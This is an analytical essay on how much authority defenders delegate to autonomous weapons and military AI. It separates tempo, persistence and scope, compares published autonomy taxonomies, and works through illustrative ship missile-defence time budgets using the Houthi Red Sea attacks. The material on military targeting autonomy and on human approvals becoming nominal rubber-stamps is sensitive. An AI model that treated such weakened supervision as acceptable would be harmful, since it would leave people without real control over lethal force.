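# Tempo, persistence and scope: what an adversary's speed forces a defender to delegate to military AI

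## What does it mean to delegate authority to a military machine?

Delegating authority to a military machine means permitting it in advance to use force, within limits, without a person approving each use. The practice predates the microchip. In May 1943 the United States first used the Fido torpedo in combat. Dropped from aircraft, it located German submarines with underwater microphones and steered itself to them. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, counts it as the first mass-produced American weapon with some autonomy in its attack in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

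An autonomous weapon, as defined in the US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition but adds that no accepted test exists for when a weapon counts as fully autonomous. The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

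The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft from the United Nations' expert group on these weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS), uses similar terms. Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that in November the states concerned agreed only to continue working for another two years.

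A common argument for giving such weapons more authority is that if missiles or drones arrive faster than people can decide, a defender who insists on human decisions will lose. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 includes a version of this argument. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the passage, in which the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But "completely autonomous" could describe a machine that reacts within a second, one that fights for a month without anyone confirming its orders, or one that chooses its targets from everything in a country. An enemy's speed might be a good reason to permit the first but no reason to permit the other two.

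### The steps of an engagement

Soldiers call the steps in attacking a target the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. When a missile flies towards a ship, a radar detects an object, and successive contacts form a track that gives the object's course and speed. The crew or the computer identifies the object as friendly, neutral or hostile. The remaining steps are the decision to fire, the firing, and an assessment of whether the target is gone or needs a second shot. Strictly, an engagement is one use of force against one target, from selection to effect, so detection and tracking come before it.

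Machines took over these steps unevenly. The American SAGE network of the late 1950s built tracks from radar reports and showed its operators which defences could reach an intruder, and the operators then gave the order. With a heat-seeking missile, the division of labour is nearly the reverse, since a pilot chooses the aircraft and the missile steers. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target in both. An autonomous weapon compares its sensor readings with a target profile, the pattern it treats as a target, and attacks if they match. Anews points out that the person who switched it on may not know which object it will hit, or when or where.

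The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be thin. The CBU-105, a bomb American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition selects a vehicle to attack. The Pentagon still classes the bomb as semi-autonomous, Work explains, because a human operator chooses the group.

Three stock phrases describe where the person stands:

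- With a human in the loop, the system waits until someone approves each engagement.
- With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless someone who is watching stops it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the engagement.

The Patriot air-defence missile has a human on the loop in its automatic mode. American crews can give an order, "engage hold", that stops the system from automatically engaging one specified target. The Patriot and its naval counterpart, Aegis, date from the 1980s, and their automatic modes exist for raids too large for human operators to cope with. These raids are usually called saturation attacks, which have more simultaneous threats than the defence can handle one by one.

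Most weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves are still defensive, as Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Their designers intend them to fire without approval only when the time budget is too small for a human response. (The time budget is the seconds left for a decision after detection, tracking and the interceptor's own flight have used up theirs.)

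### Tempo, persistence and scope

The loop phrases describe a single engagement. They don't specify how long the permission lasts or how much it covers, so three more terms are useful.

**Tempo** is how quickly a system acts after detecting something, measured in seconds, and how many actions it can take in a given time, measured in engagements per minute. A short delay doesn't guarantee a high rate, since a mine may react promptly to a passing submarine and then have nothing left to fire.

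**Persistence** is the longest time a system may act, or stand ready to act, before a human must renew its authority. Renewal is a human decision to extend authority that would otherwise lapse. Persistence is measured from activation to the point when the machine would lose its permission to fire if no human took any further action.

A machine whose authority must be renewed stops if the human does nothing, while one subject only to the veto of a human on the loop continues. A system can have both safeguards or just one. For example, if a watchful operator can veto a gun's actions but the gun's authority has no expiry time, its persistence is unlimited.

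Delegations also differ in ready time, which is how long the machine may wait with permission to fire, and firing time, which is how long it may keep attacking once it has begun. A weapon that waits for months and fires once poses a different problem from one that waits an hour and then fires for an hour. Long ready times usually depend on standing authority, which is permission given in advance to act whenever stated conditions are met.

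**Scope** is the targets, area and goals that the authority covers. Targets can be ranked roughly from narrow to wide: one chosen object; a specific group, such as the Department of Defense's example of a particular flight of enemy aircraft; a general class, such as one model of tank; and everything not known to be friendly. A second measure is the number of objects within reach that would match the target profile, rightly or wrongly. By this measure, a profile that is narrow in the deep ocean can be wide beside a port.

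Area is easy to state in square kilometres or as a volume of airspace, but goals have no natural unit. The best available way to measure them is probably to rank them by how much the machine must work out for itself. "Hit this radar" leaves it little to work out, "suppress the radars in this valley" leaves rather more, and "win control of the air" leaves nearly everything.

All three terms describe what a machine is authorized to do, which may be much less than its hardware can do. A drone with fuel for nine hours may have permission to attack for one. Authority and capacity are easy to confuse because military planners talk about capacity. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that planners expect autonomy to bring greater speed, accuracy, persistence, reach and coordination. In that list, "persistence" means how long a machine can keep operating on the battlefield, regardless of who has to renew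 its orders.

Tempo, persistence and scope are not independent in practice. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an American flying weapon that engineers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers, could fly out as far as 70 miles and search 62 square miles. Against nearer targets it arrived with more fuel, so it could search for longer and cover a larger area. Persistence and scope therefore grew together. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area expanded or the mission lengthened. His explanation does not mention how fast the weapon reacted.

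Tempo and persistence also multiply to set how many unreviewed actions a system can take before a human next checks it. A system that can engage once every ten seconds and is checked every five minutes can engage 30 times between checks, unless it first runs out of ammunition or of objects that match its profile. Scope limits the number of matching objects.

### How armies delegate to people

Armies have long had to give limited authority to people who must act quickly. Air defence is a good example, because a crew must fire soon enough to protect its assets but risks shooting down a friendly aircraft if it is hasty. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), describes the arrangements in some detail.

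The rules of engagement are at the top. These directives state the circumstances and limits under which forces may start or continue fighting. A commander uses them to declare a weapons control status "for a particular area and time". Under weapons hold, the most restrictive status, units may fire only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free therefore allows crews to shoot down unknown aircraft that they previously had to leave alone.

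Commanders can apply a status to particular weapons, volumes of airspace or types of aircraft. For example, a commander could order weapons tight for aeroplanes and weapons free for drones in a northern sector until six in the morning. This order fixes the targets, the area and the duration. If the battery then received a better radar and reacted twice as fast, none of those terms would have to change.

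The Army adjusts speed by other means, chiefly the mode of control. Under centralized control, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the crews and steps in only when necessary, which makes them more likely to engage a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range. This is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, except that here the humans supervise other people instead of a machine. Readiness is set separately by an alert state, which fixes the crew and equipment that a unit must have prepared, so a battery can be fully ready to fire and still be under weapons hold.

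The manual also covers what the Army calls autonomous operations, in which a human crew has lost all communication with its headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for firing, but under the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and directives already received. The crew may go longer without renewed orders, but its list of permitted targets does not grow. This is about as close as doctrine for people comes to extending persistence without widening scope.

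Staffing shows, on a smaller scale, that a higher tempo can go with less scope for each decision-maker. One person in a fire-control team can do several jobs when the pace is slow, but when it quickens, the Army may split the control of weapons between several positions, such as one for ballistic missiles and another for aircraft, or one for each half of the sky. Each person then works faster on a narrower task. Splitting the work no longer suffices when a raid is too large for any crew to handle.

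Armies do not keep tempo, persistence and scope fully apart. Asking a headquarters for permission takes time, and so does establishing that an aircraft is hostile. A commander who is short of seconds can gain some by moving from weapons tight to weapons free, which widens the scope of what a unit may fire on. The right of self-defence also applies under every status, so a unit may fire to defend itself even under the strictest order. Still, the manual shows that commanders can set the three separately and have the vocabulary to do so.

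Under mission command, a leader delegates a goal by stating an intent, a tolerable level of risk and the desired outcome, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues trace this philosophy to the Prussian army some 150 years ago. It depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet its principles, and for several of them answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and the setting. An instruction to keep the enemy out of a valley is harder to put into software than a list of aircraft types, because it relies on much that an officer understands without being told.

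### Four systems on three dimensions

Ships carry close-in guns, such as the Phalanx, as a last defence against incoming missiles. A crew expecting an attack can leave such a gun in automatic mode, in which it fires short bursts at fast objects on a threatening course.

The American CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, is almost its opposite. It was a deep-water mine holding a single torpedo, moored to the sea floor, with a sonar that disregarded surface ships and responded only to submarines. Once active it needed no further human decision. Work judges the risk of an unintended attack extremely low all the same, since no civilian objects moved at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay. (The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, so officially CAPTOR was never an autonomous weapon.)

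A loitering anti-radar weapon circles over an area until a radar switches on, then dives at the source. People set its loitering time, area and target category in advance, as Boulanin and Verbruggen found for loitering weapons in general.

The fourth system is a hypothetical AI that runs an air campaign, choosing targets and assigning aircraft to achieve a general aim. The new American doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", but a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, as NDTV reports. Such an AI might take ten minutes over each target, much longer than the gun, and still hold far more authority than the other three systems combined.

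The entries below are rough orders of magnitude for typical use.

| System | Tempo | Persistence: ready time | Persistence: firing time | Scope: targets | Scope: area | Scope: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | Very high: seconds from detection to firing, repeated bursts | Medium: hours, while the crew expects attack | Very short: seconds per burst | Narrow: fast objects on a threatening course | Small: a few kilometres around the ship | Narrow: stop this missile |
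| Sea mine (CAPTOR type) | Low: one shot in its lifetime | Very long: months | Very short: one torpedo run | Narrow: submarines with a matching sound | Small: the sensor's reach around a fixed point | Narrow: sink this submarine |
| Loitering anti-radar weapon | Medium: a quick dive, one attack per weapon | Medium: hours, until the fuel runs out | Very short: one dive | Narrow: radars with a matching signal | Medium: tens to hundreds of square kilometres | Narrow: destroy a radar |
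| Hypothetical AI running an air campaign | Variable: minutes or hours per target, many targets in parallel | Very long: weeks or more | Very long: strikes throughout the campaign | Wide: many classes, including buildings and people | Very large: a whole theatre of war | Broad: win control of the air |

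## Do published taxonomies of autonomy keep the three apart?

Most published taxonomies don't separate tempo, persistence and scope. Engineers began to classify autonomy in the 1970s, and most of their schemes measure how far a machine can get through one decision before a person has to agree. Some later schemes add duration and breadth, often under a single heading. Speed is rarely a separate dimension, because authors tend to treat it as a reason for wanting autonomy. On a scale that merges the three, a defender who needs a faster weapon to keep up with an adversary will also seem to need one with longer and wider authority.

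### Who makes the decision

The best-known scale comes from two engineers, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, and Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for policymakers, give the version from Sheridan's 1992 book. At level one the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level two, a few at level three and one at level four. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level seven up, the computer acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level seven, but does so only if asked at level eight and only if it chooses to at level nine. At level ten it ignores the human altogether.

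The loop phrases fit this scale well, since level five puts a human in the loop and level six puts one on the loop. But the scale ranks weapons oddly. A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode, with a sailor ready to stop it, is at level six. The hypothetical AI that runs an air campaign is also at level six if an officer can veto its strikes, although its authority covers a whole theatre of war for weeks. The CAPTOR mine, which waited in one patch of deep water and could fire only once, belongs above both, at level ten.

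The numbers also only rank the levels. Williams and Scharre point out that level six is not twice as autonomous as level three, and that nobody can compare the step from one to two with the step from seven to eight. Time appears only at level six, which allows a limited period for a veto, but the length of that period is unspecified and could be three seconds or three hours.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The model is useful for describing weapons because the four functions follow the kill chain fairly closely. The SAGE air-defence network would score high on acquiring and analysing information and low on carrying out the attack, while a heat-seeking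 missile would show nearly the opposite pattern. But the model describes only a single engagement, not how many follow or against what targets.

Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) developed a similar scheme for NASA's Johnson Space Center, with eight levels for each of four functions, which allows 4,096 different profiles. Williams and Scharre find it unclear how to treat a machine whose functions are at different levels, as nearly every machine's will be. The scheme does refine the human's veto over the computer's actions, since the time to object is preset at level four and depends on the circumstances at level five. An adjustable veto period is about as close as any of these scales comes to letting a designer set tempo.

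Other scales rise in several respects at once. Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory drew up one for drones that runs from zero, a remotely piloted aircraft, to ten, a fully autonomous one. At level one the drone flies a preplanned mission. At level four it adapts to faults and events while following an assigned tactical plan. By level eight a group of drones pursues a strategic goal with minimal supervision and picks targets of opportunity, and Clough's example is hunting for Scud missile launchers. The group operates without supervisory assistance only from level nine, by which point it also chooses tactical targets and infers the enemy's strategy. The scale therefore has no level for quick, unsupervised self-defence alone.

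Clough had a sensible reason for combining these things. Williams and Scharre explain that such levels were meant to help defence leaders track the progress of their technology programmes, and a drone that can do all of this is more advanced than one that can't. But anyone who uses the same scale to decide what a drone should be permitted to do is assuming, without argument, that less supervision comes with broader goals.

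### Adding the mission and the surroundings

A working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, tried to separate some of these factors. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and human independence, meaning how little the machine needs to interact with people. Assessors break a mission into sub-tasks, score each on the three axes, and combine the scores through successive weighted averages into a figure for the whole mission.

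The ALFUS axes for mission complexity and environmental difficulty both bear on scope, since a complex mission will often have a broad goal and a difficult environment may hold many objects that the machine could mistake for its target. But the environmental axis measures difficulty rather than size, and a small area can be harder than a large one. Human independence is the axis closest to persistence, but a drone may need no help during a flight and still have permission to attack for only ten minutes of it.

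The averaging also loses information. A mission whose two sub-tasks score two and eight has the same unweighted average as one whose sub-tasks both score five. If the eight is for choosing targets and the two is for navigation, the average doesn't show the score that people most want to know.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels of autonomy in its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, which followed a review of many studies that the department had funded. According to Williams and Scharre, the board's task force concluded that levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to its collaboration with operators. It also found that one system could be at several levels at the same stage of a mission.

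The board replaced levels with a framework for designers, who should explicitly assign each cognitive task to a human or a computer, consider how the assignment changes between mission phases and between echelons (the levels of a chain of command), and be open about the trade-offs in the design. Echelon corresponds loosely to scope, since a mission commander deals with broader goals than the operator of one aircraft. The framework also covers time, since the mission timeline can show that a drone takes over the search for targets in the second hour, but it does not require designers to set when the drone's authority expires.

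### Three dimensions, but different ones

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) proposes the scheme that looks most like tempo, persistence and scope. It too rejects a single scale of autonomy, and proposes three independent dimensions: the command-and-control relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision or task it automates. It illustrates the third with a mine and a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and neither waits for a human once activated, so they match on the first two dimensions and differ in risk only because of the task.

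Type of task covers part of what scope covers. It separates a machine that steers towards a chosen target from one that chooses the target itself. It doesn't extend to area or numbers, so two loitering weapons that select the same kind of radar get the same description even if one searches ten square kilometres and the other ten thousand. (Horowitz's division of autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems comes closer to a ranking by scope.)

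Scharre and Horowitz come close to including persistence. They describe a semi-autonomous machine as one that performs a function for some period, then stops and waits for human input before it continues. This is effectively renewal, though they don't use the term. However, their classification ignores the length of the period, so a machine that stops every minute and one that stops every month are both semi-autonomous. A gun that can fire every ten seconds could carry out six engagements in a minute or, with enough ammunition and targets, roughly a quarter of a million in a month.

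In a companion article, *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) suggests asking how much autonomy a particular mission needs. One of his examples separates persistence from scope. He judged that an aircraft cut off from communications could already strike fixed targets programmed in advance, while striking targets of opportunity would still require a human in the loop. The aircraft goes without renewed orders for as long as the link is down, but its list of targets stays the same. The U.S. Army's rules for an air-defence crew that has lost contact with its headquarters work similarly.

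### Limits on weapons

The closest match to tempo, persistence and scope comes from researchers who wanted to restrict weapons. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Because the person who activates an autonomous weapon can't foresee each strike, they describe a distance in time, space and understanding between the human decision and its effect.

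Distance in time is the period between activating the weapon and its use of force, which could be hours or months. Distance in space is the uncertainty about where in an area the force will land. Both usually make the consequences harder to predict, which adds to the distance in understanding. Software that nobody can explain adds more. Distance in time is close to persistence, because each extra day of authority allows a strike one day further from the decision.

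Boulanin and colleagues strengthen the link by holding that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. On another reading of the laws of war, the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. If it begins at activation, a mine's months of waiting are part of one long attack, and the people who laid it must be able to judge that whole period in advance.

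They go on to list the limits that people can place on the weapon itself:

- the type of target and the narrowness of the target profile
- the spatial and temporal scope of its operation
- its effects, including the type and number of munitions it can deliver
- fail-safes, which deactivate it if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area or period

"Scope" in this list includes time. Boulanin and colleagues pair time with space because a mobile weapon that runs for longer covers more ground, and because its surroundings have longer to change. That is a good reason to examine the two together, but one can still change without the other. For example, a gun fixed to a wall can stay armed for a year while covering the same area.

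Boulanin and colleagues conclude at one point that a weapon's speed, duration and area of operation all need limits, which is nearly the same as tempo, persistence and scope. But their detailed list of limits includes none on speed. They return to speed when they discuss what human beings can manage. A ship under attack by many missiles has to identify and engage them at machine speed, and the people supervising can't keep up. They recommend compensating with stricter controls on the weapon's parameters and its surroundings, which implies that a force that raises tempo should narrow the rest of the machine's authority. Whether a force under attack could follow this advice is a separate question.

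Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapts a five-level scale of human control by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The scale runs from a human selecting every target and starting every attack, at the top, to a program doing both with no human involvement after activation, at the bottom. The paper keeps this scale separate from what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. It then connects them with rules that set the minimum level of human control for a given combination of mission, place and weapon.

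Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the two highest levels of human control the default and have states agree on exceptions. A supervisor with a veto might be enough for a weapon that defends an occupied ship or base, such as the Phalanx gun. Loitering always counts in favour of more human control. Their "what" and "where" cover most of scope, and loitering covers part of persistence. They leave out speed, even though the weapons they exempt have to react very quickly. They grant the exemption because of what the weapon protects.

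### Taxonomies of AI agents

Researchers have also classified AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with some independence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks and settings in which they can work). This divides scope more finely than the military schemes do. For example, a program that schedules aircraft repairs might pursue a complicated goal in a narrow field, and would score high on goal complexity and low on generality.

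These four ratings describe capacities, though, and an owner can permit a very general agent to do only one narrow job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to describing authority. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This is a single scale much like Sheridan and Verplank's, and it also leaves out how long the agent runs, so an observer could be watching for a minute or a year.

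### How the schemes compare

| Taxonomy | What it mainly measures | Tempo | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides and who acts | Mostly omits; a veto period of no fixed length | Omits | Omits |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Automation of four functions | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Proud, Hart and Mrozinski | The same, with eight levels per function | Partly captures, through two kinds of veto period | Omits | Omits |
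| Clough | Overall progress of drones | Omits | Omits | Merges with lack of supervision and size of group |
| ALFUS | Mission, environment and human independence | Omits | Merges into human independence | Partly captures, then merges by averaging |
| Defense Science Board | Division of work between human and computer | Omits | Partly captures, through mission phases | Partly captures, through echelon |
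| Scharre and Horowitz | Relationship, complexity and task | Omits; an advantage of autonomy | Merges into the human-machine relationship | Partly captures, through type of task |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Limits on weapons and their use | Names it, but sets no measure | Captures, under one heading with area | Captures targets and area |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Human control required for each use | Omits | Partly captures, through loitering | Captures, as mission and place |
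| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Capacities of AI agents | Omits | Omits | Splits into goal complexity and generality |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | Omits | Omits | Omits |

None of the eleven schemes uses exactly tempo, persistence and scope, and only Boulanin and colleagues name speed, duration and area together. Another author may have used the three, but the eleven include the schemes that later writers borrow from most.

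The table also supports the second suspicion, that tempo usually appears as a reason for autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz list improved reaction time among the advantages of automation, along with safety, lower staffing costs and the ability to work without communications. Williams and Scharre name speed as one of five things autonomous systems can bring to a force, and add that a machine's decisions need not be as good as a human's if being faster gives a large enough advantage. The military planners Boulanin and Verbruggen describe also expected autonomy to bring greater speed. The exceptions are the veto periods in the older scales and the one sentence about limiting speed.

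A commander can limit a weapon's tempo without changing the rest of its authority. A gun might have to wait five seconds before each burst so that a sailor can object, or be allowed only two engagements a minute, and still have the same targets, area and expiry time as an unrestricted gun. Taxonomists have a respectable reason for leaving tempo out, since a machine whose shots nobody has to approve will fire as fast as its sensors and computers allow. On this view, speed follows from delegating the decision. But because people can also restrict speed separately, a scheme that mentions tempo only as a motive gives analysts no way to ask how much of it a defender needs.

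### Are three dimensions too few?

Boulanin and colleagues consider thirteen characteristics when deciding how much human control a weapon requires: six of the weapon, four of the environment and three of the user. Speed is not among them, but several of the thirteen could change the consequences of an attack even if tempo, persistence and scope stayed the same.

Tempo and persistence already set an upper limit on the number of engagements, but a commander can also cap the number directly. If a gun that can fire every ten seconds is allowed four engagements before it must wait for a person, it will use up its authority in about 40 seconds of continuous firing, even if time remains on its permission. This kind of cap belongs with persistence because it works like an expiry time measured in shots instead of minutes. It may be more useful than a time limit in a saturation attack, when a great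 deal can happen before a timer runs out.

The effect of each shot is harder to fit into tempo, persistence and scope. A larger warhead aimed at the same target, in the same place and for the same purpose, can kill more bystanders while all three stay the same. Anyone assessing whether an attack is lawful has to consider that effect separately.

Williams and Scharre hold that whether a machine follows fixed rules or adapts to its surroundings hardly matters for deciding on the right amount of human control, because the important thing is the level of control. Boulanin and colleagues answer that complex systems, especially those that learn, are less predictable and therefore harder to supervise. They seem to be right, but the problem is largely one of scope. If two weapons are both permitted to attack tanks, but one uses a learned classifier that also responds to some tractors, more objects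 within that weapon's reach will match its target profile. Its scope is then wider in practice than its owners intended, and they may not find out until they test it on tractors. Complexity is therefore best treated as uncertainty about a weapon's actual scope.

Boulanin and colleagues also draw attention to the kind of target, which a count of matching objects misses. A profile for soldiers carrying rifles might match fewer objects than one for incoming missiles, but a soldier can surrender or be wounded, after which it is unlawful to attack him. A measure of scope therefore has to include what the targets are as well as how many there are.

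The most serious omission is the quality of supervision. It depends partly on tempo and persistence, since a person can't assess ten targets a second and attention fades over a long watch. But it also depends on training, screen design, how many machines each person has to watch, and trust. Boulanin and colleagues report that operators monitor a system less carefully the more reliable they believe it to be. They also warn that if people merely rubber-stamp the targets a machine proposes, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one presented as remotely controlled.

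The same can happen to renewal. An officer who presses a button every ten minutes because a light comes on gives the weapon a nominal persistence of ten minutes. But if the officer has no fresh information about the area, or no time to consider it, the weapon's authority actually dates from the last time someone was in a position to refuse.

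## When is an attack too fast for a human to approve each response?

An officer can refuse a shot only if there is time to look at the target before the chance to fire passes. For a ship under missile attack, a few distances and speeds are enough to estimate that time. A single missile has to be extremely fast to leave no time for human approval, but a group of ordinary missiles can easily do so.

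Navies learned how little time they could have to respond in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet missiles. According to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, the loss heightened navies' existing worries about reaction times, and the American Phalanx gun followed.

### The time budget of a ship

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The distance at which it comes into view, in kilometres, is about 4.12 times the sum of two square roots: that of the radar's height and that of the missile's, both in metres. A radar 20 metres up can therefore see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres:

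4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6

Suppose the crew must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, with an interceptor that flies at 0.9 kilometres per second. The time available is how long the missile takes to fly from the horizon to the interception point, minus how long the interceptor takes to reach the same point:

seconds available = (27.6 − 5) ÷ missile speed − 5 ÷ 0.9

A supersonic missile travelling at 0.85 kilometres per second leaves about 21 seconds for tracking, decision and launch, while a subsonic one at 0.3 kilometres per second leaves about 70 seconds. All these inputs are illustrative, and a real radar may not detect a small missile the moment it crosses the horizon.

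The equipment takes up some of those seconds. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Britain's Rapier missile takes six seconds from detection to launch. If the equipment here takes as long, a human has about 15 seconds to decide on a response to the fast missile and about 64 for the slow one.

If an approval takes five seconds, the crew has enough time in either case to approve a shot at a lone missile. A missile at this height would have to fly at nearly 1.4 kilometres per second, about four times the speed of sound, to leave too little time for one approval.

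That assumes the first shot hits. To leave time for a second shot at the fast missile, the first interception has to happen about 10 kilometres out. The missile reaches that point sooner and the interceptor has further to fly, so the 21 seconds shrink to fewer than ten. The equipment takes six of those, which leaves the officer less than four. A crew that wants time for a second shot therefore can't spend five seconds approving the first, even against one missile.

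### How numbers use up the seconds

Eight approvals at five seconds each take 40 seconds. That fits the slow raid's budget of 64 but not the fast raid's 15, in which one officer could approve only three. More missiles therefore have much the same effect as faster ones. With the same illustrative ship and five-second approvals, these are the highest speeds at which one officer could still approve a shot at every missile in a raid that arrives all at once:

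| Missiles arriving together | Highest speed, km per second | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | Four times the speed of sound |
| 4 | 0.72 | Twice the speed of sound |
| 8 | 0.44 | A little above the speed of sound |
| 16 | 0.25 | An airliner |

An attacker who can't build a faster missile can still leave the defender too little time to approve each shot by buying more slow ones. The defender can respond by adding officers, much as the U.S. Army splits weapons control between several positions when the pace quickens. Three officers could approve shots at eight fast missiles within 15 seconds if they had agreed beforehand who would cover each part of the sky.

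Missiles may also arrive one behind another, in what the US Navy calls a stream raid. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that the Navy tested Aegis destroyers in 2017 against a stream of supersonic missiles flying just above the sea. If a missile appears every three seconds and each approval takes five seconds, the officer falls two seconds further behind with each missile. If each shot must be approved within 15 seconds of its missile appearing, the officer approves the sixth just in time and the seventh too late. If the missiles come at least five seconds apart, the officer can keep up until the interceptors run out.

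### One approval for a whole raid

An officer can save most of this time by approving the raid as a whole. "Engage all eight" takes about as long to say as "engage that one", so approval takes five seconds instead of 40, which is short enough even for the fast raid. All of the saving comes from covering more targets with one decision, which widens the scope of the authority from one chosen object to a specific group.

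How much it widens depends on how the officer defines the group. A closed list covers only the eight tracks on the screen, so a ninth missile, or an airliner that strays into the area, needs a new decision. An open description might be "everything approaching from the north-east at more than 200 metres per second for the next two minutes". This copes better with a raid that is still arriving, but it also covers objects nobody has seen yet.

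An intermediate option is to approve the missiles in groups. The fast raid's 15 seconds allow three approvals, so the officer could divide the eight missiles into two groups of three and one of two. Each missile gets less attention than it would alone, but the officer can still hold fire on a group that looks odd. A crude rule for how much to widen each approval is to divide the number of missiles by the number of approvals that fit in the time available.

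Ignoring missiles that will miss also reduces the number of approvals needed. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe how Israel's Iron Dome estimates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. If five of the eight missiles were heading for open water, the officer would have just enough time to approve the other three responses separately. But the officer would be trusting software to identify the harmless missiles, and if it wrongly dismissed one, the result would be a hit on the ship rather than a wrongful shot.

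### How much time crews have had

In late 2023 the Houthis, a Yemeni militia, began firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, taken from a February 2024 CBS television report, includes an interview with Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason. He said his crew could see an incoming ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived, and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. The remaining time was presumably spent tracking the missile, predicting where it would fall and getting an interceptor to it.

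Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS that these ballistic missiles travel at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 1.3 kilometres per second. They are more than one and a half times as fast as the fast missile in the worked example, which would hit the ship about 33 seconds after crossing the horizon. Yet a ballistic missile gives roughly two to four times as much warning, because it climbs high enough for radar to detect it from far away. A missile's speed is therefore a poor guide to the time budget unless its height is also known.

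Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney gave a similar figure after a deployment in which his ship engaged Houthi weapons 51 times. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes him as saying the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was heading for them and whether they could reach it, then make sure nobody was on deck. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission...* notes that crews also have to choose a weapon.

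These accounts suggest that five seconds is optimistic for an approval. At nine seconds each, an officer could approve only one shot in the fast raid and seven in the slow one, so even eight subsonic missiles would be too many. But a crew only has to clear the deck once per raid, and later approvals may go faster.

The captains' accounts are good evidence that trained crews can decide how to respond to a single ballistic missile in well under half a minute, though they come from officers describing their own successes. They are weaker evidence about saturation attacks. According to Nieberg, the USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles on 26 December 2023, but this took place over ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes.

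A person may have enough time to approve a response but too little to judge it well. In 2003 a Patriot operator who approved a mistaken shot had under ten seconds between detection and impact. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that the operator was in practice only a witness.

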